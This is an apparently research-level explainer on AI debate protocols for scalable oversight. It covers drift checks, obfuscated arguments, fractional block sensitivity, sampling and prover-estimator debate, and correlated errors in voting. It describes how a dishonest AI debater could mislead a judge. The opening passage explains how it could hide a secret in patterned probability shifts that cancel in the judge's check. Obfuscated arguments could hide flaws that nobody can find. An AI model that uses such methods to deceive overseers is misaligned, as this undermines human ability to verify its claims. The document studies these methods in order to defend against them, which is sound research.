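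To limit the slower leak, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to a drift as well as to a single probability. When he objects to a drift, the judge estimates the true probability for each of the last W rounds, sums Alice's signed errors, and rules against her if the total is at least √W/(4d) in absolute value. Honest errors tend to cancel in this sum, whereas a constant shift accumulates. An Alice who shifts every probability by 1/(d√W) or more wins at most one time in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time.

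This check takes far more work than an ordinary dispute. It can detect shifts below 1/(16d) only if the window is longer than 256 rounds. The judge draws 192d² ln(100W) samples for each round in the window, or about 11 billion in total for W = 256 and K = 1. Detecting a shift half as large requires a window four times as long and slightly more than four times as many samples.

Alice can also evade the check by raising some probabilities and lowering others in a pattern that she and the reader have agreed on. The shifts cancel in the judge's sum, but the reader can still decode them. Holland and colleagues therefore claim only that the check limits the strategy they studied. Some leaks don't depend on a numerical tolerance. In another of their examples, a program searches a list for any marked entry and looks slightly more often in one half of the list if the secret is yes. Every entry it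 returns is correct, but which half it comes from is a clue to the secret.

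## How sensitivity to wrong subclaims sets the cost of debate

Doubly efficient debate works only for arguments short enough for Alice to write out in full. In a recursive debate, she gives only an outline. She splits her claim into subclaims, Bob picks one to dispute, she splits that one, and they continue until the judge can settle the remaining subclaim. The debate about the number of primes below 16 works this way. An argument with 99 subclaims at each of five levels rests on about 9.5 billion basic claims, and a single debate reaches only one of them.

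### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob has to pick a false subclaim, but he may not know which one is false. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, where both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can feasibly find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a number that is hard to factor.

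As a small example, suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were, 2^8050 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8,051. The remainder is actually 2,274, so Bob knows Alice is wrong, but the calculation doesn't give him the factors. If 8,051 has factors other than 1 and itself, one of them must be below 90, so Alice splits her claim into two subclaims, that 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 45 and that it has none from 46 to 89. One of these subclaims is false, and Bob has to work out which.

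Here Bob can try numbers until he reaches 83, since 8,051 is 83 × 97. If the number is the product of two 300-digit primes, a computer can still show within a second that it isn't prime. But picking the right interval every time would amount to factoring the number, and no efficient method for that is publicly known. If Alice offers q intervals in each of d rounds and Bob guesses, he reaches the flaw with probability 1/q^d, which is roughly 1 in 10^300 for two intervals and about 1,000 rounds.

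The judge can't let Bob win just for saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, because Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument. Barnes and her colleagues encountered this difficulty in debates between people about physics problems. When they checked a single step of an obfuscated argument, it was almost always right, just as in an honest one.

### Measuring sensitivity

If neither debater can locate the flaw, Bob can still check subclaims at random. His chance of success depends on the aggregator, the rule that computes the truth of the main claim from the truth of its subclaims. Suppose there are 99 subclaims. If all of them must be true, a single false one makes the main claim false, and Bob will probably miss it. If only a majority must be true and Alice says that two-thirds are, many of the subclaims she calls true must be false for the main claim to be false, so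 Bob is more likely to find one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ. Suppose someone changes the answers to the subclaims at random, so that each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The changes may be correlated in any way. The aggregator is ρ-stable at the true answers if, for every ε, the answer to the main claim then changes with probability at most ρε. A larger ρ means that rarer errors can overturn the main claim.

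The smallest such ρ is the fractional block sensitivity, which Avishay Tal and a separate group, Justin Gilmer, Michael Saks and Srikanth Srinivasan, introduced in 2013. A sensitive block is a set of answers that reverses the main answer if all of them change together. To calculate ρ, give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least zero and

maximise the sum of all w_B, where the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1.

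This optimization problem is a linear program. Multiplying each weight by ε turns it into the probability of changing exactly that block. Each subclaim then changes with probability at most ε, and the main answer changes with probability ρε.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each subclaim i a weight t_i of at least zero, and the task is to

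minimise the sum of all t_i, where the subclaims in every sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1.

For example, suppose Alice says that six of nine papers support a claim and that the majority decides. Changing any two of the six reverses the result. There are 15 such pairs, and each paper belongs to five of them, so each pair can have weight 1/5, for a total of 3. In the dual, each of the six papers gets weight 1/2. The weights of the two papers in each pair then sum to 1, and the six weights also total 3, so ρ = 3.

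The weights are fractions because whole blocks that don't overlap can leave some subclaims out. *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2013) starts from an older measure, the largest number of sensitive blocks that fit without overlapping. If five of seven papers support the claim, only two pairs fit, but a weight of 1/4 on each of the ten possible pairs gives a total of 2.5.

In general, if m subclaims are supposedly true and k of them must change to reverse the majority, ρ = m/k. If two-thirds of a large number of papers support the claim, a sixth of all the papers must change, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 papers support it, changing any one of those 50 reverses the majority, so ρ = 50.

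Suppose the main claim is true only if all q subclaims are true. If Alice says they are all true, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so ρ = q. If she says that exactly one is false, ρ is only 1, because the answer can't be reversed without changing that subclaim, and Bob knows to check that one.

The dual weights can also be uneven. Suppose a verdict on a contract requires that a particular country's law applies and that a majority of nine opinions are favourable, and six of them are. The question of which law applies gets a weight of 1 and each favourable opinion gets 1/2, so ρ = 4. For an ε-robust computation, equal weights give a ρ of at most 1/ε. This verdict isn't robust, because one wrong answer about which law applies can overturn it, but with these weights Bob checks that answer more often than the others.

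### Sampling a subclaim by its weight

Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen turned these weights into a debate protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026. The parties agree in advance on the aggregator, the number of levels d and a limit ρ on the sensitivity. Alice answers the main question, and each level then has the same steps:

1. Alice splits the current question into q subquestions and answers all of them. If her answers don't lead to the answer she is defending, she loses.
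2. Bob solves the dual linear program for her answers. If the total weight is above ρ, her argument is too sensitive and she loses.
3. Bob picks a subquestion at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Alice must defend her answer to it at the next level.

After d levels, the judge answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer is the same.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent has written a social science paper, and Alice defends its claim that a statistical assumption is justified. The judge would accept this if most of the correct, published papers on the subject supported the assumption. Alice says that two-thirds do and lists them, and Bob picks one from her list at random. If the majority is actually against her, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a paper that doesn't qualify. She then has to defend including that paper, perhaps by splitting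 the question into claims about its data and methods.

To see why this works in general, suppose Alice's answer to the current question is wrong. Her answers to the subquestions must lead to that wrong answer, or she loses at once. Correcting all her wrong answers to the subquestions would reverse the result, so the subquestions she answered wrongly form a sensitive block. By the constraints of the dual program, this block has weight at least 1. The total weight of all the subquestions is at most ρ because she passed the sensitivity check, so Bob picks one she answered wrongly with probability at least 1/ρ.

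When he does, she has to defend another wrong answer at the next level, and the same argument applies. After d levels, there is a probability of at least 1/ρ^d that she has already lost or must defend a wrong answer to the judge. So if Alice's original claim is false, she loses the debate with at least this probability, whatever her strategy.

Bob only has to solve the linear program, which he can do without knowing which subclaims are false or being able to answer them. The program can have up to 2^q constraints, so this is practical when q is small or when the aggregator is as regular as a majority vote.

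At ρ = 4 and d = 5, Alice loses at least one in 1,024 debates on average when she defends a false claim. With 7,071 debates, the judge has a 99.9% chance of seeing her lose at least once. This is far fewer debates than the 9.5 billion basic claims in the full argument, which has 99 subclaims per level.

The factoring trick doesn't help Alice much under this protocol. With 99 intervals, her argument has a sensitivity of 99 and fails the check. With two intervals per level, her argument passes but needs about 1,000 levels, and the judge can refuse to hold a debate that long.

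An honest argument that needs every step to be right fails for the same reasons. In a discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes pointed out that a stability requirement rules out such arguments. She regards obfuscation mainly as a problem of completeness, since a judge can always stay safe by ignoring arguments that might be obfuscated. Brown-Cohen and Irving reply that enough independent evidence for the basic claims makes a stable version of the argument possible, though they leave open how often people can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

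### Why fewer questions are not enough

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better without more information about human judgment. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker. The checker sees every subclaim in the argument, can exchange any number of messages with Alice, and can ask up to m questions of the oracle that represents human judgment. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every point where the argument splits, then some change to the oracle's answers reverses whether the main claim is true but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρ^d.

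A checker that is right at least two-thirds of the time in both situations therefore needs at least ρ^d/3 questions. At ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 342 questions. The protocol needs that many debates, up to a constant factor, and the judge answers one question in each.

The proof uses the weights on the sensitive blocks. In the example with nine papers, the majority would reverse if neither paper in one of the 15 pairs supported the claim. When that pair is chosen at random, each of the six papers is in it only a third of the time. If each paper's support depends on a similar vote about nine smaller claims, changing a random pair of those claims for each of the two papers has the same effect, and any particular smaller claim changes at most a ninth of the time. After d levels, a question about a basic claim exposes the change with probability at most 1/3^d.

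Mathematicians already knew that sensitivity multiplies in this way when one function feeds into another. Gilmer and his colleagues study such compositions in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013), and their results lead to the same lower bound when the basic claims are independent.

The bound counts the questions Bob asks as well as those the judge asks. In doubly efficient debate, the judge needs only one answer from the oracle, but Bob has to know the answers to all the basic claims, and there could be 9.5 billion of them. The proof also assumes that no two basic claims are the same, because if they all came down to one question, the checker could settle them all by asking it.

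The most important assumption is that human judgment is a black box. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that a protocol could use the inner workings of human judgment the way sum-check uses those of an ordinary computation, but they don't rule out relaxing the assumption in some other way.

The random blocks in the proof also limit how many errors any debater can tolerate. Suppose ρ = 4 and d = 5, Alice works out the main claim from her own answers to the basic claims, and each answer is wrong only once in 1,024 times. If her errors combine in the worst possible way, she can still be wrong about the main claim every time.

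### An honest debater who makes mistakes

By the protocol's completeness theorem, Alice passes every check and always wins if she has a sufficiently stable argument and answers every question in it correctly. The theorem does not cover an Alice who occasionally gets a subclaim wrong.

The underlying theory has the same gap. Bob's sampling is closely related to the randomized verifiers that Aaronson introduced in *Quantum Certificate Complexity*. As Kulkarni and Tal define them, such a verifier must accept if the claimed list of answers matches the true list exactly, and must reject at least half the time if the two lists lead to different results. If the lists differ but lead to the same result, as when an honest debater has made a few harmless mistakes, the verifier may accept or reject.

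Suppose Alice is right that most papers support a claim, but she has listed one paper that doesn't. If Bob picks that paper, she loses, even though she would still have a majority after correcting the mistake. If the judge holds 7,071 debates and rejects the claim when Alice loses any of them, she will pass only about 3% of the time, even if she loses just one in 2,048 debates on average.

As in spot-checking, the judge can count losses instead and accept the claim if there are few enough. This works only if an honest Alice loses clearly less often than a cheating one. Li and colleagues don't state how high her error rate can be, so the following estimate is derived here from the theorems and the definition of ρ-stability.

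Let η be the highest probability that any one of Alice's answers is wrong, given the debate so far. Assume that her original claim is true, that the judge answers correctly, and that trusted random numbers decide which subclaim Bob picks. At each level, she can lose in three ways:

- **Bob picks a wrong answer.** This happens with probability at most η, provided that her mistakes don't increase the weight of the answers she got wrong. For a majority vote it is usually less than η, because Bob picks only from the papers that she lists as supporting.
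- **Her answers lead to the wrong result.** If enough answers are wrong, they contradict the claim she is defending. By the definition of ρ-stability, this happens with probability at most ρη, even if her mistakes are correlated.
- **Her answers fail the sensitivity check.** A few mistakes can make a stable argument look too sensitive.

With 99 papers and a limit of 4, she must list at least 66 as supporting to pass the sensitivity check, since 66/17 is about 3.9 and 65/16 is about 4.1. Her chance of failing depends on how many more than 66 papers support the claim. If exactly 66 do, leaving out any one of them can make her lose, and the probability of this can be as high as 66η.

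If 88 papers support it, she has to leave out 23 before she fails. She leaves out at most 88η papers on average, so the probability of leaving out 23 or more is at most 88η/23, which is less than 4η. This bound also covers the case where her answers lead to the wrong result, because she would have to leave out 39 papers for that. Including the chance that Bob picks a wrong answer, she loses at each level with probability at most 5η.

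Over d levels, her total chance of losing is therefore at most d(1 + ρ)η, as long as failures of the two checks together have a probability of at most ρη at each level. A false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. To leave room for a threshold between the two, let the honest Alice lose at most half as often as that. The error rate she can afford is then

η ≤ 1/(2d(1 + ρ)ρ^d).

At ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1 in 51,200.

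The factor 1 + ρ allows for correlated mistakes. If mistakes are independent, Alice practically never leaves out 23 papers at these error rates, so only the chance that Bob picks a wrong answer matters. She can then tolerate an error rate of 1/(2dρ^d), or 1 in 10,240. She may be able to tolerate nearly the same rate when mistakes are correlated, because she can run both checks herself before she sends her answers and rework any that fail.

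The table gives the limits for ρ = 4, assuming that Alice has as much room in the sensitivity check as in the example with 88 papers.

| Levels | False claim loses at least | Tolerated error rate, correlated mistakes | Tolerated error rate, independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 8 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 1,920 | 1 in 384 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 51,200 | 1 in 10,240 |
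| 10 | 1 in about 1 million | 1 in about 105 million | 1 in about 21 million |

If mistakes are independent, a debater who answers 99.9% of questions correctly is accurate enough for three levels but not for five. With five levels, by this estimate, such a debater could lose up to one debate in 200, about five times as often as a false claim is guaranteed to lose. A particular cheat might lose more often than guaranteed, but the judge can't rely on that.

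The counting rule also takes more debates. At five levels, if an honest Alice loses once in 2,048 debates and a cheating Alice loses once in 1,024, the judge needs about 114,500 debates and accepts the claim if Alice loses at most 80 of them. The probability of a wrong verdict is about 0.1% whether Alice is honest or cheating. This is 16 times as many debates as the strict rule needs to catch a false claim with the same confidence.

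A stricter sensitivity limit makes honest mistakes easier to tolerate. Lowering ρ from 4 to 3 raises Alice's allowed error rate from 1 in 10,240 to 1 in 2,430, if her mistakes are independent. But she also needs stronger evidence, because she must list at least 74 of the 99 papers as supporting instead of 66.

It also helps to use fewer levels with more subclaims in each. Three levels with 10,000 subclaims each cover a trillion basic claims, which is more than five levels with 99 each would cover. But Alice then has to answer 30,000 questions in each debate instead of 495.

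Trusted random numbers matter because Bob may not want to follow the protocol. When Alice makes no mistakes, the completeness theorem holds against any Bob, because there is nothing for him to find. If she makes mistakes and he may choose freely, he can pick one of them. With 99 answers per level, the probability that she makes at least one mistake is up to 99η. At five levels, this lowers the tolerated error rate to about one in a million, or less if Bob can predict where she will go wrong later. To follow the protocol, Bob only has to solve a linear program and draw a random number, so a trusted computer could do his job.

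Mistakes by the judge are a separate problem. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove that when debaters learn from the judge's verdicts, a few misjudged debates can cause many more mistakes in what they learn.

Whether Alice can reach the required accuracy depends on the kind of mistakes she makes. If her errors are random, taking the most common of five answers to each question reduces a 1% error rate to about 1 in 100,000. But if she gets the same questions wrong every time, the limits in the table hold only on average over many claims. Suppose 88 of the 99 papers at the top level support her claim, and she always lists those 88 plus one that doesn't. Her claim is true, but Bob picks the wrong paper in about one debate in 89, so she loses at least 23 times as often as the counting rule allows.

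## Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published prover-estimator debate in June 2025 and released a corrected version in July 2026. It is older than the sampling protocol, in which Bob picks subclaims at random and hopes to hit a false one. In prover-estimator debate, Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to prove him wrong. She can't do that reliably if neither of them can locate the flaw in her argument.

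### How a debate runs

Alice answers the main question with yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw then turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer. Each of the d levels has the same steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
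2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. The answers may depend on one another, so he has to cover every combination of them.
3. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the aggregator turns it into a 1 (true) or a 0 (false) for the current claim.
4. If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for the level. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed. If she said "about right", she earns nothing.
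5. Alice picks a subclaim to debate at the next level.

After the last level, the judge settles the remaining claim. The scoring is the same, except that the judge's answer replaces the draw. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor at each level, so the judge's answer counts most.

In the earlier example, six of nine papers support a claim and the majority decides, so ρ = 3. Suppose there is one level and the stakes grow by a factor of 3, from 1/3 to 1. Alice correctly answers yes, but Bob gives yes a probability of only 40%. The initial draw matches her answer 40% of the time, which is worth 0.4/3, or about 0.13, on average.

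Alice says "too low" and lists the papers. To stay consistent, Bob has to make a majority appear in only 40% of draws. The least conspicuous way is to say that, with probability 60%, a random pair of the six papers doesn't support the claim. Each paper belongs to a third of the pairs, so Bob gives each an 80% chance of supporting the claim. Alice earns nothing on average from this comparison. She then picks one of the six papers and says that 80% is too low. The judge reads it and agrees that it supports the claim, so Alice earns 0.2 at the full stake. Her average total is 1/3.

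Bob could instead tell the truth once the papers come up. The draw would then always produce a majority, and Alice would earn (1 − 0.4)/3 = 0.2 at that level and nothing afterwards, which again brings her total to 1/3. She would have earned the same 1/3 from the initial draw alone if Bob had told the truth from the start, so lying gains him nothing.

### Probabilities instead of a flaw

Suppose Alice uses the factoring trick to claim falsely that a large number is prime. She offers 100 intervals, and neither debater can tell which one contains a factor.

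Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0. He says exactly one subclaim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 99% chance of being true. His draws always make the main claim false, which is consistent with his first answer. Alice has to bet against one of the 99% figures. If she says "too low" about an interval she has no special knowledge of, she earns 0.01 with probability 99% and loses 0.99 with probability 1%, so she averages zero, as she would if she said "too high".

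The general proof uses indistinguishability instead of finding the flaw. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test Alice could carry out on a list of answers to the subclaims, the average result for the true answers differs by less than some small δ from the average result for answers drawn from his probabilities. Both averages are over all the questions on which the debaters train. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had introduced almost the same notion in 2021 and called it outcome indistinguishability.

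Alice's earnings at each level are the result of such a test. If the aggregator were given the true answers, it would return the true answer to the current claim. Bob's earlier probability for that claim was also indistinguishable from the truth, so betting against it would gain her almost nothing. She can therefore earn at most about 2δ per level. The initial draw still pays her, but only about as often as her answer to the main question is correct.

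The proof that a suitable Bob exists starts with one who considers every combination of answers equally likely. If Alice has a test that separates his draws from the truth, his probabilities are shifted in the direction the test indicates. This step repeats as long as she has such a test. The procedure is online gradient descent, and a standard theorem limits how many corrections it can need. The resulting Bob makes these corrections in turn, using Alice's own strategy to do so.

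Nobody can run the procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a Bob of limited size exists, and training would have to find him. AISI suspects that any construction needs exponential time and lists the question as an open problem.

The upper bound on Bob's size is also large. In the July 2026 version, it contains a factor of 2^(3q), because he needs a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers, and it grows in proportion to 1/δ². If the stakes grow by a factor of ρ = 4 at each of five levels, the initial reward is 1/1,024. To keep Alice's undeserved gains below 5% of that, δ must be about four in a million. With q = 9 subclaims per level, 2^27/δ² is then about 8 × 10^18, before any other factors. With q = 99, 2^297 alone has 90 digits. A trained Bob might be much smaller, since the bound has to cover every possible Alice, but the theorem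 doesn't guarantee this.

Bob also needs access to what Alice knows. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob might be allowed to see Alice's reasoning. If Alice is a much stronger model, he expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### What an honest Alice needs

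An honest Alice needs an argument whose sensitivity is at most ρ at every split, and she must be able to answer every subclaim in it correctly. If both conditions hold, no Bob can keep her average payoff below a fixed minimum.

The reason is easiest to see when the stakes grow by a factor of exactly ρ. Let e be the error in Bob's probability for the current claim, and let e′ be his largest error on any subclaim. By the definition of ρ-stability, his draw gives the wrong result for the current claim with probability at most ρe′. Alice knows the right direction, so before multiplying by the stake she earns at least e − ρe′ on average. She then picks the subclaim with error e′. The next stake is ρ times as large, so she can make up the shortfall of up to ρe′ at the next level. Bob can keep passing his error down until the judge's answer exposes it at the bottom. Across all levels, Alice earns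 at least 1/ρ^d times Bob's initial error, and the initial draw makes up the rest of 1/ρ^d.

A single wrong answer can spoil this. Suppose Alice mistakenly counts a seventh paper as supporting the claim, and Bob knows it. He gives the main claim a probability of 90%, so that she starts a dispute. Then he gives the right answers for the other eight papers and a 90% chance that the seventh supports the claim. Alice thinks he is wrong only about the seventh, so she picks it and says "too low". The judge finds that the paper doesn't support the claim, and she loses 0.9. Her average total is about −0.57 instead of 1/3, although her answer to the main question was right.

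With five levels the imbalance is far worse. At ρ = 4, Alice is guaranteed an average of only 1/1,024 on questions where both conditions hold, but she can lose about 1 on a question where one of them fails. Such failures must therefore be much rarer than 1 in 1,024. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and an accuracy parameter ε of 0.05, the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows each condition to fail on only about 1 question in 80,000. If training then brings the debaters close enough to equilibrium, the theorem guarantees that Alice answers more than 75% of questions correctly, although the model it starts with could answer about 99.999% of them correctly.

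This is the only allowance the theorem makes for honest errors, and the allowance per answer is even smaller. Alice has to judge nine subclaims at each of five levels, or 45 in one debate. If her mistakes are independent, she can get at most about one in 3.6 million answers wrong. The estimate for the sampling protocol with the same ρ and d was one in 51,200. Strictly, the condition covers every subclaim in the argument, including those the debate never reaches. If each claim splits into nine subclaims over five levels, there are 66,429 subclaims in total.

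AISI asks whether a new proof could reduce the accuracy that Alice needs to choose a subclaim. It also suggests aiming for honesty instead of correctness, because the present theorem guarantees nothing about what Alice will say when a question has no answer she can reliably find. AISI's tentative definition would count her as honest if no small program that can consult her does much better than chance at telling her correct runs from her incorrect ones. She would then have no practical way of noticing her remaining mistakes. Nobody has yet proved that a debate protocol achieves this kind of honesty.

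### The error in the first version

The theorem published in 2025 was wrong because its definition of stability limited changes in the conditional probabilities of subclaims instead of their marginal probabilities. A subclaim's marginal probability is its overall chance of being true, while its conditional probability takes the answers to earlier subclaims as given. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors for the July 2026 version, found the error and repaired it, starting from the three original authors' protocol.

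For example, suppose all six supporting papers are sound, but Bob says there is a 90% chance that all of them are and a 10% chance that none is. His marginal probability for each paper is then off by ten percentage points. If we use his probabilities to draw the papers' soundness one at a time, the first paper has a 90% chance of being drawn as sound. In that case, Bob gives each of the other five a conditional probability of 100%, which is correct. If the first is drawn as unsound, he gives each of the others 0%, which is off by 100 percentage points.

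Under the original definition, an argument only had to withstand estimates that stayed close to the truth after every possible sequence of earlier answers. Bob's estimates in this example are far off after one sequence, so the argument did not have to withstand them. But nine times out of ten Alice would see the other sequence, where no error exceeds ten points, and the majority would still be wrong in 10% of draws.

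The first version also assumed that an error in the main claim would be at most half as large as the largest error among the subclaims. This assumption fails with marginal probabilities. If changing some group of answers reverses the result, Bob can change the whole group with probability ε, which makes the result wrong with probability ε. So ρ is at least 1 for any claim that its subclaims could overturn, and errors can grow as they pass from subclaims to the main claim. The repaired theorem accounts for this growth with the factor ρ^d. The limit on Bob's size also increased, from a factor of 2^(2q) in the version with conditional probabilities to 2^(3q).

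### True claims without a stable argument

Some true claims have only sensitive arguments. Suppose Alice correctly claims that a 100-step proof is valid, which requires every step to be right. Bob can give the main claim a probability of 0 and each step 99%, as he did for the number that wasn't prime. His probabilities are consistent, and Alice can earn only 0.01 from the judge's answer. With one level and ρ = 4, a stable argument would have guaranteed her 0.25.

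So the protocol doesn't accept this claim, even though it is true. That makes the protocol less useful, but it doesn't lead it to accept more false claims, because the soundness proof doesn't assume that Alice's argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that the overseer can tell whether training has worked from Alice's average payoff, which falls below a known level if she can't find stable arguments. But at ρ = 4 and five levels, that level is about 1/1,024. If payoffs typically vary by 0.1 from one debate to the next, measuring the average to within a tenth of 1/1,024 takes about a million debates.

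AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step, for instance where Alice spells out what a question means before she presents her evidence. If she misreads the question, all the evidence that follows may be irrelevant. According to AISI, the theorems treat such steps as known to everyone, including Bob, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

Basing each fragile judgment on independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but the result may not be safe. If the pieces share a hidden flaw, the new argument can be stable and still lead to a different answer from the original. The judge would need to know that the pieces are independent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to establish this in general.

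Barnes praised the theory but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscation. In *Debate update*, she and Christiano had posed the problem as distinguishing a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she thinks the new protocol doesn't solve their original examples. She contrasts the search for hidden factors with an argument that a primality test works. Both are long, and a single false step can ruin either. But the debaters understand the mathematics behind the test well enough to judge a proposed lemma quickly, so they would know which branch contained any flaw. Nobody understands where the factors are in that way. Barnes wants a protocol that accepts the argument for the primality test but not the one about factors, whereas prover-estimator debate rejects both as too sensitive.

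She suggests the problem might also be avoided if obfuscated arguments rarely come up in practice. They may be hard to construct for arbitrary claims, or honest debaters may usually be able to find a compact and stable argument for what they know. In her own experiments, people might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving agreed with Barnes. He wants more experiments with human participants and data sets designed to provoke obfuscation, because he considers most later studies too weak to detect it. Barnes called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading" and expected it to change. The July 2026 version kept the title, though its abstract refers to mitigating the problem. Her objection seems partly right. The protocol protects the judge from obfuscated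 arguments, but it does so by rejecting honest ones that look the same to Bob.

### Average guarantees and fixed strategies

The 75% in the theorem is an average over the questions used in training, so it doesn't guarantee that Alice's answer to any particular question is correct. She could be right on all the easy questions and wrong on a quarter of the total, including the ones that matter most. Bob's probabilities also only have to match the truth on average, so he may be badly wrong about individual claims.

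The guarantee also depends on which debater fixes a strategy first. The construction of Bob's strategy repeatedly calls Alice's, so hers must be fixed before his can be built. The result is a Stackelberg, or leader–follower, equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy knowing that Bob will choose his best response to it. If she changes how she lies, Bob's existing strategy may no longer work against her, and the theorem guarantees only that some other strategy would.

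The sampling protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* avoids both limitations for the same class of arguments. Bob's sampling rule doesn't depend on Alice's strategy, and an honest Alice with a stable argument wins against every Bob, so following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy for each of them, meaning that it works regardless of how the other plays. The guarantees also hold in the worst case, for every claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had believed that their protocol needed an average-case analysis. The newer protocol avoids this difficulty because Bob never has to say how likely a subclaim is to be true.

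Dominant strategies should also make training easier, because neither debater has to keep adjusting to the other. In prover-estimator debate, the payoffs of an Alice who is always right and one who is always wrong may differ by as little as 1/1,024, so training has to bring each debater's payoff to within a small fraction of 1/1,024 of the best possible. Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on the game in *When Debate Fails*, but the models settled into degenerate strategies.

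## Errors that are correlated or chosen by an adversary

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), John von Neumann worked out how far voting can correct the errors of unreliable sources. Debate theorists later borrowed his construction, which works only if the sources fail independently.

### Von Neumann's majority vote

Von Neumann wanted to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he expected this to be possible because animal brains carry out long chains of computation with noisy components.

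His basic part takes three signals and passes on the value that at least two of them share. Suppose the three inputs should agree, each is wrong independently with probability η, and the part itself malfunctions with probability p. The output is then wrong with probability

p + (1 − 2p)(3η² − 2η³).

The second bracket is the chance that two or more inputs are wrong. With p = 1%, an error rate of 10% falls to 3.7% after one round of voting, 1.4% after two and 1.1% after three. It can't fall below 1%, because the last part may fail. If p is 1/6 or more, repeated voting drives the error rate of every signal towards 50%. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) explains that parts with more inputs can tolerate more noise. With 11 inputs, the limit on p is about 31.5%.

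In a working machine, the three inputs to a part may disagree. Von Neumann's full construction therefore needs p below 0.73%, and it roughly triples the number of parts for every step in the longest chain. A chain of 20 steps would need about 3.5 billion parts. He called this impractical and proposed carrying each signal on a large bundle of lines instead, and removing errors by voting among the lines. The machine has to shuffle the lines between votes, because three lines that branch off from one line always carry the same error, and a vote among them can't correct it.

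Von Neumann assumed that malfunctions were independent, but he wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let them depend on each other.

### Independent evidence in a debate

The first version of prover-estimator debate used a simplified form of this construction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an argument in which every step must be right. Alice supports each basic claim with several independent pieces of evidence, and the majority decides. At each level above, she builds several copies of each combined claim from fresh evidence and takes the majority again. Here, independence means that each piece is very likely to be right even if some of the others are known to be wrong.

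If a claim rests on ten subclaims and Alice is independently wrong about each 10% of the time, she is wrong about at least one of them 65% of the time. If she instead takes the majority of 11 independent pieces of evidence for each subclaim, each wrong 10% of the time, the chance that she is wrong about any subclaim falls to 0.3%. But if she does this at each of five levels, every basic claim needs 11^5, or 161,051, independent pieces of evidence.

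The proof also relied on the original, faulty definition of stability. Under the corrected definition, the votes make the argument more sensitive, raising ρ from 10 to about 18. To deny the main claim, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims fails, and that six of its 11 pieces of evidence, chosen at random, are false. Each piece then has only a 5.5% chance of being false. Without the votes, he would have to give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false, which is a larger error for an honest Alice to expose. The evidence may be independent, but Bob's estimates don't have to treat it that way.

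AISI asks for theorems that turn unstable arguments in ordinary language into stable ones, as error correction does for computations.

### Eleven judgments with one cause of error

Voting fails more simply when the errors themselves have a common cause. Suppose 11 judgments are each wrong only 5% of the time, but always together because they share a misconception. The majority is then wrong 5% of the time, about 170 times as often as with 11 independent judgments that are each wrong 10% of the time. More votes don't help:

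| Number of judgments | Majority wrong: independent errors, 10% each | Majority wrong: one shared cause, 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5% |
| 101 | about 1 in 10^24 | 5% |

A majority vote can be less accurate than a single judge. If 11 judges are each wrong 10% of the time and always err in groups of exactly six, the majority is wrong 18% of the time.

Testing the judges one at a time won't reveal any of this, because their individual error rates look normal. Much weaker correlations also matter. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, points out that if the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.01, an unlimited number of judges is worth no more than 100 independent ones. By the bound in the post, a majority of judges who are each wrong 10% of the time could be wrong about 0.6% of the time, however many of them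 vote. The correlation is hard to notice because two such judges are both wrong on 1.09% of questions instead of 1%, and it would take about 140,000 questions with known answers to tell the difference reliably.

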